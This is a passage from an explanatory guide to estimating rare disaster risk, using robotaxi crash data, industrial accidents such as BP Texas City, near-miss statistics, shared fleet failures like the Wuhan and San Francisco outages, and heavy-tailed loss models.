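Waymo's results do not transfer to other companies' cars, and outsiders cannot do these calculations for most of those companies. Tesla does give a distance, claiming 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents." If "notable" meant any injury, then by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as 7.9 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times IIHS's human benchmark of 1.49. Tesla would need about 2 million miles without an injury crash to show that it matched that benchmark. Understanding AI found that Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from then until mid-March 2026, but Tesla removes almost all the important details from its federal reports, including descriptions of the crashes.

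Zoox had five crashes with injuries between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, some of them with a test driver on board. May Mobility, which runs small services in several American cities, had two. In one of May Mobility's crashes, the safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, which kept the car from steering itself, and the car hit a fire hydrant. Without published mileage, these counts do not give a rate.

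Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. At IIHS's human rate, that distance would produce about 176 injury crashes, more than enough for a narrow interval. But the Chinese government publishes no crash data, and its censors remove posts that show automated cars crashing, according to Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. An analyst therefore has no crash count to divide by those miles, and should record the crash rate as unknown rather than treat the lack of reports as zero crashes.

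## Decide whether minor incidents can predict disasters

Two fatal crashes are too few to measure a death rate, and a disaster that kills dozens of people may not happen once in the life of a fleet. People therefore estimate the rate of major losses from minor events, which are common enough to count. They multiply the rate of minor events by the share that become major. If a plant has 500 small leaks a year and one leak in 10,000 causes an explosion, it will have an explosion about once every 20 years.

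The number of leaks comes from the plant's own records. The one-in-10,000 share usually has to come from other data, such as records from other plants or from the same plant in earlier decades, and the estimate will be wrong if the plant's current share is different.

### Heinrich's triangle

The best-known claim that the share is fixed comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. According to The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, Heinrich worked with about 1,500 organisations and concluded in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. The three numbers form a triangle with the major injury at the top, which safety managers have used ever since.

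Nobody can check the original figures. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* cites a 2002 book by Fred Manuele, who noted that the files behind Heinrich's ratio no longer exist and that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explaining why.

Yorio and Moore (2018) pointed out that the triangle combines the claim that minor and major accidents occur in a triangular ratio with the claim that they have similar causes. The claim about causes matters more for prevention, because without it a manager who prevents 300 near misses has no reason to expect one fewer major injury.

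Yorio and Moore tested the claim about the ratio on American mines and, according to ISHN's *The safety triangle*, found that less severe accidents in a mine help to predict a later death there. This supports a weaker version of the triangle, in which minor accidents are a warning sign but the ratio need not be 300 to 29 to 1. A badly run mine may have more accidents of every kind, so the finding does not show that preventing the minor ones would prevent the deaths. Most deaths in American mines happen one at a time, so the finding may not apply to disasters such as an underground explosion.

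### The best injury rate before the explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower's gauge covered only the bottom 9 feet, and shortly before an explosion it showed about 8 feet of liquid when there were 158.

The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and the liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off. It formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around office trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum below the stack. It injured another 180 people, according to the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents.

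Eight months before the explosion, the refinery's managers told a senior BP executive that their injury rate was the "best ever". A contractor had died in a fall that May, but BP's formula gave a death the same weight as any other recordable injury. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety in 2005 had also started well.

Other figures were getting worse. Incidents in which the refinery lost containment of a substance rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The stack had released flammable material eight times in earlier years, and the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most startups. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated these events.

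At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel under former US Secretary of State James Baker to review its five American refineries. The Baker Panel's report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) found that the company had greatly reduced personal injuries but had mistaken this for evidence that its refining processes were safe. Personal injuries come mostly from slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Campaigns for seat belts and handrails can reduce these injuries, but they don't address the leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and failed equipment that cause explosions.

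The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, which left less attention for rare disasters. Workers at the refinery understood the danger better. In late 2004, consultants surveyed 1,080 of them and found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents".

The refinery case shows that injury rates can improve while the risk of an explosion grows, although one case cannot show how often this happens. It happens because minor events in any system predict major ones only to the extent that the two share causes.

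Suppose slips and falls at a plant cause 200 injuries a year and kill one worker every ten years. Leaks injure two workers a year and have a 1% yearly chance of causing an explosion that kills 15. Expected deaths are 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25 a year. If managers halve the slips and falls, injuries drop from 202 to 102, but expected deaths drop only to 0.20 because the chance of an explosion is still 1%.

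### A different mix of crashes

The IIHS and Waymo benchmarks imply between 6 and 15 fatal crashes per 1,000 injury crashes for human drivers. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would predict one to three fatal crashes, and there were two. But a count of two is also compatible with a ratio several times higher or lower, so this agreement is weak evidence that the human ratio holds for Waymo's vehicles.

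A good reason to doubt it is that driverless cars have different kinds of crashes. Jang compared the types using the federal reports, which include companies that publish no mileage. Jang used a language model to sort the crashes, based on the companies' descriptions, into the categories that NHTSA uses for a national sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison covered 2021 to 2024 and included 576 crashes of cars with no driver on board. Jang repeated it under five definitions of a reportable crash and accepted only the differences that appeared under all five.

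Two differences passed this test. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 19% and 56% as large. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the share was between 23% and 46% as large.

Jang also found that in rear-end crashes serious enough to involve an injury, an airbag or a tow, the automated car was the striking vehicle about once for every eight times it was struck (95% interval: once for every 4, approximately, to once for every 20). Among human drivers the ratio is one to one, because each two-car collision has one striking vehicle and one struck. The rear-end figures from Teoh and colleagues imply a ratio of about one to seven for Waymo. The two results are not independent, because both studies used the federal reports.

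These are shares of crashes, not rates per mile. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and an automated fleet has 200 over the same distance, and each total includes 20 single-vehicle crashes. The fleet's single-vehicle share is half that of human drivers, but its rate of single-vehicle crashes per mile is the same. This isn't the case for Waymo, whose mileage shows that it has far fewer single-vehicle injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Other companies had about a fifth of the driverless crashes in Jang's comparison, and outsiders can't check this for most of them.

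The model also sorted some crashes incorrectly. Where the companies had filled in a field that revealed the crash type, the model's label matched it 74% of the time. For single-vehicle crashes, its errors were mostly overcounts, so the true share is probably even lower. The finding on turns is less secure. A cruder check, based on how the companies coded each vehicle's movement, supports it in the simple comparison but not after Jang reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which driverless cars crash.

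The companies' wording also influenced the model. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model classified it that way in only 7. Jang therefore used the points of contact for the rear-end result. That result could still make automated cars look safer than they are if they get hit more often because they brake abruptly.

An invented example shows how the mix affects the ratio:

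| Per 1,000 injury crashes | Human drivers | Automated fleet | Automated fleet with a new type of crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-vehicle, 1 in 25 fatal | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Other familiar types, 1 in 300 fatal | 900 | 975 | 965 |
| New type, 1 in 2 fatal | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Fatal crashes | 7 | about 4 | about 9 |

The human ratio predicts 7 fatal crashes for either fleet. That is too high if the machine differs from human drivers only in avoiding a deadly kind of crash, and too low if 1% of its crashes are of a new and much deadlier kind. An analyst can correct for the familiar types by applying a separate human ratio to each one, but no human ratio exists for the new type.

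### From near misses to crashes

Another approach uses the machine's own near misses instead of the human ratio. The most common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would touch if neither changed speed or direction. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of two seconds. Researchers often count an encounter as dangerous if the time to collision falls to 1.5 seconds or less.

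Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, reviewed 56 sources and found no measure that works for every type of encounter. The simple form of time to collision suits cars in the same lane, while turning and crossing traffic needs a two-dimensional version. For pedestrians and crossing vehicles, researchers can measure the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it, but only after the encounter is over. Errors in the sensor data can also produce false near misses, for example when the software loses a car behind a lorry or confuses it with another.

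A count of near misses is still not a crash rate. To get from one to the other, researchers use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. They record the shortest time to collision in each encounter, keep those below a threshold, and fit a curve to how far below it they fall. Extending the curve to zero seconds, which means contact, gives the chance that a near miss becomes a crash:

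p = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here u is the threshold in seconds, σ describes how widely the near misses spread below it, and ξ describes how quickly near misses become rarer as they get more extreme. If u is 1.5 seconds, σ is 0.4 and ξ is −0.2, the term in brackets is 0.25, and raising it to the fifth power gives about 1 in 1,000. A junction with 1,000 such near misses a year should therefore have about one crash a year.

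The answer is very sensitive to ξ:

| ξ | Chance that a near miss becomes a crash | Crashes at this junction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 1 in 110 | 9 a year |
| −0.20 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 a year |
| −0.25 | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 65 years |
| −0.30 | 0 | None, ever |

With 100 near misses to fit, the standard error of ξ is about 0.08, so the data could not reliably tell these values apart.

The method assumes that near misses are independent, that traffic conditions stay the same, and that crashes are extreme outcomes of the same process that produces near misses. The last assumption is the rule about shared causes again. A car that detects obstacles a little late will produce many near misses and a few crashes, and the curve can be used to estimate the crashes from the near misses. But a car that fails to detect one unusual kind of trailer may hit one without any earlier near misses. The formula also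 estimates only how often vehicles collide, not how many people die as a result.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, checked such predictions against police records for five junctions in Leeds. They simulated five hours of human-driven traffic at each junction, using a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real driving, and applied extreme value theory to the simulated near misses. When they fitted a separate curve to each hour and averaged the predictions, the results for all five junctions fell within the 95% interval for the real crash rate, compared with only three when they pooled the five hours into one curve. At one junction with one crash a year, averaging gave a prediction of 1.79 crashes a year and pooling gave 0.01.

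Five out of five is less impressive than it sounds. Each junction had between one and eight crashes in three years, so the intervals are wide. Guessing 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have scored five out of five, although with a somewhat larger average error.

Liu and colleagues also tried two alternatives, which did worse. A standard traffic simulator that follows fixed driving rules gave no usable predictions, perhaps because the team had not tuned it to each junction as earlier studies had. Counting the crashes that the trained model itself produced gave zero at some junctions and 47,304 a year at another, where the real figure was 2.67. The model had learned from data with plenty of near misses but hardly any crashes. A developer that tests automated cars among simulated human drivers could have the same problem, so realistic near misses in a simulator do not guarantee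 realistic crashes.

### Precursors of one particular disaster

The most direct use of the rule is to take a specific disaster and count the events that lead up to it. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board, FlightGlobal reported. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, then searched existing data for earlier close encounters between helicopters and airliners there.

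FLYING's *NTSB Urges 'Immediate Action' at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair* defines close encounters between aircraft as those with less than one nautical mile of horizontal separation and less than 400 feet of vertical separation. From October 2021 to December 2024, there were 15,214 close encounters in 944,179 commercial flights, or about 13 a day. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically, according to Michigan Public (2025).

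Those 85 cases allow a rough estimate. The two aircraft would collide if they passed within about 65 feet horizontally and 20 feet vertically. If the encounters were spread evenly over all distances up to 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, about one in 230 would be a collision, or one every nine years. The true rate was probably lower because pilots and controllers try to keep aircraft apart, but even a rate ten times lower, one collision in 90 years, would be high for a single helicopter route.

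These encounters were good precursors because they shared their main cause with the collision. The NTSB blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route too close to a runway approach and for failing to review the available data regularly. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the FAA also ignored recommendations from local controllers. Calling the encounters good precursors relies on hindsight, since investigators examined this airport only after a collision. Other airports may have had similar numbers of encounters and no accident.

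For automated systems, an analyst can choose precursors in the same way:

| Disaster | Poor guide | Better guide |
|---|---|---|
| Refinery explosion | Slips and falls | Leaks, overfilled tanks, alarms out of service |
| Driverless car hits road workers at 65 mph | Scrapes in car parks | Late braking for stationary objects, entries into closed lanes |
| Faulty update disables a whole fleet | Injury crashes per mile | Faults that staff found only after release, and how many cars already had them |

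California's order to stop Waymo's freeway driving followed encounters with construction zones, which are precursors of the second kind.

Precursor counts can also mislead because they often depend on people who have reasons not to report. Some workers at Texas City feared punishment if they reported problems. The share of planned safety fixes that the refinery completed on time also fell, from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. A manager there said the drop came after BP removed this measure from its bonus formula. The chemical industry has since adopted standards for process safety indicators, according to CSB's *To Mark the 20th Anniversary of Fatal BP Texas City Refinery Disaster*.

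Driverless cars have an advantage here because their sensors can log every hard stop and late swerve, whether or not anyone reports it. But the companies keep those logs, and NHTSA's reporting order covers only crashes.

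## Estimate losses from failures shared across a fleet

Near misses in a fleet's logs mostly show how cars behave individually, so failures that affect many cars at once need a separate estimate. These failures can occur because the cars run the same software. If the software misreads a closed lane in one car, it will probably misread the same lane in the next car that arrives.

### The beta-factor model

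The simplest model of shared failures is the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s for nuclear safety equipment with several identical parts. Suppose a fleet has n units and each unit fails r times a year on average. A fraction b (the beta in the model's name) of each unit's failures comes from shared causes and affects all the units at once. The rest affect one unit alone.

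The fleet then has n × (1 − b) × r single failures a year and b × r shared failures a year. The second figure does not include n because a shared failure affects every unit at once, so multiplying by n would count the same event n times.

With 1,000 units that each fail 0.01 times a year, a b of 0.1 has these effects:

| | No shared failures | One-tenth shared |
|---|---|---|
| Single failures a year | 10 | 9 |
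| Shared failures, each hitting 1,000 units | None | 0.001 a year, or one in 1,000 years |
| Average unit failures a year | 10 | 9 + (0.001 × 1,000) = 10 |
| Yearly variance | 10 | 9 + (0.001 × 1,000²) = 1,009 |
| Unit failures in a typical decade | 100 | 90 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It rises a hundredfold because squaring makes an event that hits 1,000 units count a million times as much as one that hits a single unit. The average doesn't change, so the two fleets would look equal in a comparison of average rates.

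A decade has a 99% chance of containing no shared failure, so the second fleet will almost certainly look 10% safer than it is. That error is small, but it grows with b. In the two-fleet example, half of the automated fleet's 2 expected deaths a year come from the shared failure, so a typical decade has about 10 deaths even though the average is 20.

The hard part is choosing b. Nuclear analysts can count shared failures in databases such as the NRC's, and often start from a value of about 0.1, but nobody keeps a comparable public database for driverless cars. The model also assumes that every shared failure hits the whole fleet, while real ones often hit only part of it. An analyst can account for this by assigning separate probabilities to failures that hit, say, 1%, 10% and 100% of the cars.

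### Why miles don't help much

A larger fleet does not provide evidence about shared failures any faster, because each fleet-year counts as one trial regardless of the fleet's size. If the 500-million-mile fleet grew tenfold, one year would provide as much evidence about ordinary crashes as ten years at its current size, but still only one trial for a faulty update that reaches every car.

The break-even probability in the two-fleet example is 4% a year. At that probability, a fleet has a 66% chance (0.96^10) of going ten years without a disaster. At the assumed 1%, the chance is 90%. Ten years without a disaster therefore do little to distinguish an acceptable fleet from an unacceptable one. To rule out 4% at 95% confidence, the operator needs 74 years without a disaster, the point at which 0.96^N first falls below 5%. Ruling out 1% would take 299 years.

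Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, so its record covers about six fleet-years. With no mass-casualty failure in that time, the 95% upper limit on the yearly chance of one is 39%. The actual chance may be far below 39%, but the record is too short to show that. The early years are also weak evidence about today's fleet, which is much larger and runs different software.

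Miles driven still provide some evidence about shared failures, because a larger fleet meets more unusual situations and one car may reveal a fault before it affects many cars at once. Observing several operators also adds fleet-years faster, so ten operators could accumulate 74 fleet-years in under eight calendar years. But pooling their records assumes that the operators have similar chances of failure and do not all depend on the same phone network or map supplier.

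### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Shared failures that kill nobody are much more common, so there are more events to count. The largest single stoppage in China involved Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. Police began receiving reports of cars blocking roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who said that at least 100 cars had stopped. The doors opened, but some passengers stayed inside because of the surrounding traffic, reportedly for nearly two hours in some cases.

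Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos in which other vehicles had run into the stopped cars. One passenger's car halted on an elevated ring road, where a rear-end collision could easily have been fatal. Caixin Global puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars. At least 100 failed, so the outage may have affected only about a tenth of the fleet, though the share could be higher.

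The official explanation is still only "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published 100 days after the outage, states this as fact and adds that the lost connection triggered a programmed stop in place. This explanation seems plausible, since a message in one car also gave a "network issue" as the cause, but neither Baidu nor the authorities have confirmed it. Wuhan's transport bureau had promised to publish its findings. By September, Baidu had disclosed neither the cause nor its repairs, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

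The outage also affected companies whose cars kept running. In April, China stopped issuing new permits for highly automated cars, which kept every operator from adding robotaxis or entering new cities, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Regulators finished an industry-wide review in late June, and some cities then resumed issuing permits, The Star reported in *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen.

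Baidu's return to Wuhan has been slower. In early August, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that people could book rides in three districts, but FintecDaily found that users in one of them waited a long time without getting a car. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reported that in late November local officials were describing road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return of commercial service. After nearly eight months, service had clearly not returned to its old scale.

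### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

In San Francisco, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of the city and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road while they waited.

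An invented example shows how such a backlog can grow. Suppose 800 cars share 50 remote staff, each of whom can answer one question a minute. On an ordinary day each car asks once an hour, so the staff get about 13 questions a minute and can answer up to 50. During a power cut, each car asks after every ten minutes of driving, which would produce 80 questions a minute if all the cars kept moving. The queue grows until about 300 cars are stopped, each for about six minutes, and the 500 still driving ask 50 questions a minute, which is all the staff can answer. If the company doubled its fleet without hiring more staff, 1,100 cars would be stopped during a power cut.

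The cars in this example share a weakness, the help desk, even though none has a fault of its own. An analyst could not detect that weakness from a crash rate measured on ordinary days. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, says Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, gives the city's account of the harm and includes figures from Waymo. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymos in the outage area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, about two per car on average. The figure counts stoppages, although SFCTA describes it as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The car eventually drove on by itself in 96% of cases, and people had to retrieve it in at least 63.

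A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed two fire responses, including the one at the substation. Stopped Waymos also blocked city buses or trams in seven reported incidents. Emergency dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. SFMTA lists no deaths or injuries from the stoppages, but it doesn't say what happened to the patient who was waiting for the ambulance.

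Some of the harm in these figures would have happened even if humans had been driving every car, because a power cut of that size also jams human traffic. SFMTA acknowledged that it could not easily separate the effects. It also thought its records missed many incidents, because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

After its cars stalled during a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo released an update that gives them more information about power cuts. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos stalled there again, this time in traffic after a fireworks show. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them away. An update for one trigger may therefore leave the fleet exposed to another. After the power cut, Koopman told Insurance Journal that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake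 properly (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

### Recalls of every car at once

When a company recalls driverless cars, it usually files a formal report of a safety defect with NHTSA and then updates the software, without bringing the cars back to a garage. These reports give analysts dates and numbers for faults that every car shared.

Waymo introduced the school-bus fault in a software release dated 20 August 2025, which improved how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a rule to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software classed some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove past while its stop arm was still out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 cars and lists 12 police citations and no collisions.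 The first known event was on 22 September, and the last car received the repair eight weeks later.

The repair did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles, all ordinary passenger cars, also passed the bus. Government Technology reported another case, in which the school district said a Waymo had passed a bus while a student was still in the road.

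The clustering is clearer when cars enter closed freeway lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars, lists 13 entries into closed work zones: one in Phoenix on 11 April, five there on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. If these events had occurred independently over the 38 days, the chance of at least one day with five or more would be about 1 in 2,000, and two such days would be far less likely. The cars were evidently meeting the same closures and failing in the same way.

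Waymo began installing a repair on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. After California's ban, Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide, according to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

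Waymo then announced two recalls on 20 November, one for the closed lanes and one for police officers' hand signals, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each covered 4,488 cars, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Waymo had already corrected how the cars responded to hand signals when it filed that recall. It still had no final repair for closed lanes at the end of the month, so it was keeping the cars off freeways.

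### From stopped cars to deaths

The reported harm from these incidents consists of delays, blocked emergency vehicles, trapped passengers, traffic violations and some damaged cars. None was a mass-casualty event, so presenting them as disasters overstates the evidence.

The seven cases here, counting a recall over flooded roads, show that shared failures of some kind happen often, probably more than once a year in a large fleet. The share that could kill many people is still uncertain. If each case were a random draw from all possible shared failures, seven cases with no mass-casualty event would be compatible with a share of up to 35%. The 100 cars in Wuhan cannot be treated as 100 separate draws, because they stopped on the same evening, apparently for the same reason.

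Breaking the estimate into parts lets people dispute each one separately. Waymo's cars each cover roughly 54,000 miles a year, so the 500 million miles in the two-fleet example would take about 9,300 cars. If half of them are on the road when a fault occurs, the fault would have to cause one death for every 46 cars on the road to kill 100 people. A fault that stops cars in city streets would probably cause far fewer deaths, but one that made cars ignore stationary objects at 65 mph might reach that rate if nobody stopped the fleet first.

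The analyst can then write a row for each kind of shared failure, listing its yearly chance, the number of cars it would reach, the share of those cars that would hurt someone, and the time until somebody stops it. The total expected harm is the sum of the expected harm from each row. The share of cars that would hurt someone is usually the least certain number, so it needs a range.

### Hacked and disabled cars

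Unlike a software fault, an attacker can choose the worst moment to strike. In *Cyberphysical Risks of Hacked Internet-Connected Vehicles* (2019), Vivek, Yanni, Yunker and Silverberg modelled what would happen if someone disabled many connected cars in Manhattan at once. They simulated traffic on multilane roads, worked out how often stopped cars would block every lane, and applied the result to the street network. Stalling about 10% of the cars at rush hour would make it hard for emergency vehicles to get through, and stalling about 20% would stop traffic completely.

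The effect rises steeply because a stopped car matters much more when others block the lanes beside it. Suppose, as a simplification, that a three-lane street has 20 car positions per lane in each block. If disabled cars fill 10% of the positions at random, the chance that all three lanes are blocked at a given point is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. A ten-block route has 200 such points, so the chance that it stays open is 0.999^200, or 82%. If disabled cars fill 20% of the positions, the chance that the route stays open drops to 20%.

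Today's robotaxis are too few to disrupt a large city's traffic this way. Waymo's 4,488 cars are spread over many cities, and in each one they make up far less than a tenth of rush-hour traffic. The thresholds matter for forecasts of much larger fleets. The Manhattan model also covers only cars that stop, so it doesn't estimate the deaths an attacker might cause directly by steering or accelerating them.

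Human-driven cars share much of this risk. In 2010, a former employee of an Austin car dealership used its repossession system to disable more than 100 customers' cars. In 2015, two researchers took control of a Jeep on a highway through its internet connection, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A fair comparison therefore attributes only the additional risk to automation. That risk comes from a central system that can command the cars and from the lack of a person on board who could brake.

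### Human drivers also fail together

The beta-factor model applies to people too. Alcohol was involved in about 30% of US traffic deaths in 2023, or roughly 12,400, and those deaths cluster at night and on weekends. But this shared cause mostly increases the number of separate crashes rather than making many cars fail at once.

Weather comes closer to a true shared failure. In February 2021, ice on a highway in Fort Worth, Texas, led to a pile-up of about 130 vehicles that killed six people, more than died in all the fleet failures described above. But those six deaths were a tiny part of the roughly 43,000 US traffic deaths that year, so b for human drivers is probably very small when the analyst counts deaths.

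Shared training can also give many people the same bad habit. American Airlines taught its pilots to use the rudder in ways that encouraged large movements. In 2001 one of them moved it so forcefully that the tail fin broke off an Airbus A300, and 265 people died. The NTSB listed the training programme as a contributing cause. Other pilots had taken the same course, but only this crew crashed, because the accident also depended on turbulence and a sensitive rudder control. Human errors with a shared cause may happen at different times, which gives an airline a chance to correct the training after the first accident.

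### What limits a shared failure

The connection that spreads a fault across a fleet can also spread its repair. Waymo installed the school-bus update on all 3,067 cars within 13 days. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an empty car that came to an impassable stretch of water on 20 April 2026. By the end of that day, according to NHTSA, every affected car had new maps and tighter limits on driving in bad weather. No regulator can correct every human driver in a day. But installation is only part of the delay, since someone first has to notice the fault and understand it. A repair can also fail, as when the closed-lane incidents returned about 14 weeks after Waymo's cars went back to freeways with a repair.

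Staged releases put new software on a few cars first. In the beta-factor example, suppose half of the shared failures come from updates that fail as soon as they are installed, and the operator first tries each update on 10 of the 1,000 cars. Those failures then affect 10 cars instead of 1,000, and the yearly variance falls from 1,009 to about 509. The remaining variance comes mostly from shared causes that staging does not affect, such as network failures.

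In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once instead of in stages, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

Staged releases work less well for faults that need an unusual trigger. Waymo's August 2025 release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known school-bus event came after that. The full fleet received 12 citations in about seven weeks. At that rate, a trial on 5% of the cars would have produced about one every twelve weeks, so a short trial could easily have missed the fault.

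Software diversity limits how far a fault can spread. If half of the 1,000 cars ran software from a second developer, with the same failure rate but different faults, shared failures would happen twice as often, but each would hit 500 cars. The average would stay the same, and the shared part of the variance would fall from 1,000 to 500. The Wuhan case offers some evidence, because rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their services in China were running normally.

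Systems from different developers can still share faults. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than expected if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs were hard to handle, and different programmers made mistakes on them. An analyst who treats two developers' failures as independent should therefore also show the result with some shared failures.

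The last defence is a car that can reach a safe place without help. Stopping was not enough for the passengers on Wuhan's ring road, and Zhu thought the cars should have pulled over to the roadside. According to 凤凰网科技, China finished drafting a mandatory standard in June 2026 that requires cars to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote assistance using only their on-board systems. The requirement addresses the suspected cause in Wuhan, but nobody has published results showing how often cars built to it would manage to pull over in dense traffic.

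Waymo suspended service in San Francisco at 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to pull over and park, but the city received the most reports of stuck or obstructive cars between 6 and 8 p.m. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, so crews might have had to free them in a particular order. SFMTA wants regulators to require operators to have emergency plans that grow with the fleet and to test them with city agencies, including in exercises on the road if a city asks for them.

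## Allow for disasters missing from the record

No driverless fleet has had a shared failure that killed many people, so average harm calculated from a fleet's record leaves out the harm such a failure would cause. That average can be far too low when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large events cause much of the total harm.

### Why the average of a record can be too low

The Pareto distribution is a standard model of a heavy tail. If the smallest possible loss is 1, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

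P(loss > x) = x^(−a)

where the exponent a determines how quickly large losses become rare. With an exponent of 1.2, about one loss in 16 exceeds 10, and one in 250 exceeds 100.

The mean loss is a/(a − 1), or 6, but the median is only about 1.8. The largest 1% of events exceed 46 and average 278, so they account for about 46% of all expected harm. A record of 50 events has a 60% chance (0.99^50) of containing none of them. In records without any, losses average about 3.2, roughly half the true mean.

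Halving the typical error in the average takes four times as many events for most kinds of data, but 64 times as many with this exponent. Even a record of 1,000 events has a 37% chance of containing none of the largest 0.1% of events, which account for 32% of expected harm.

An analyst can instead fit a Pareto curve to the record and calculate the mean from its exponent. With 50 events, the 95% interval for the exponent runs from about 0.9 to 1.5. At 1.5 the mean is 3, and at 1 or below it is infinite. Real losses have some upper limit, and knowing it improves the estimate. If no loss could exceed 1,000, the mean in the example would be about 4.7. Fitting a curve assumes that the largest events come from the same process as the smaller ones, as does extrapolating from near misses to crashes.

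### Which losses have heavy tails

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009), found that Pareto tails fitted deaths in terrorist attacks and the number of customers who lost power in American blackouts. The exponents were about 1.4 and 1.3, close to the one in the example, although the data could not rule out some other heavy-tailed curves. Daily changes in share prices have a lighter tail, with an exponent of about 3, so their averages settle much faster.

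An ordinary car crash can kill only so many people, because two cars rarely hold more than ten. The number of seats limits deaths on board an airliner. The worst accident in aviation, a collision between two Boeing 747s in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people.

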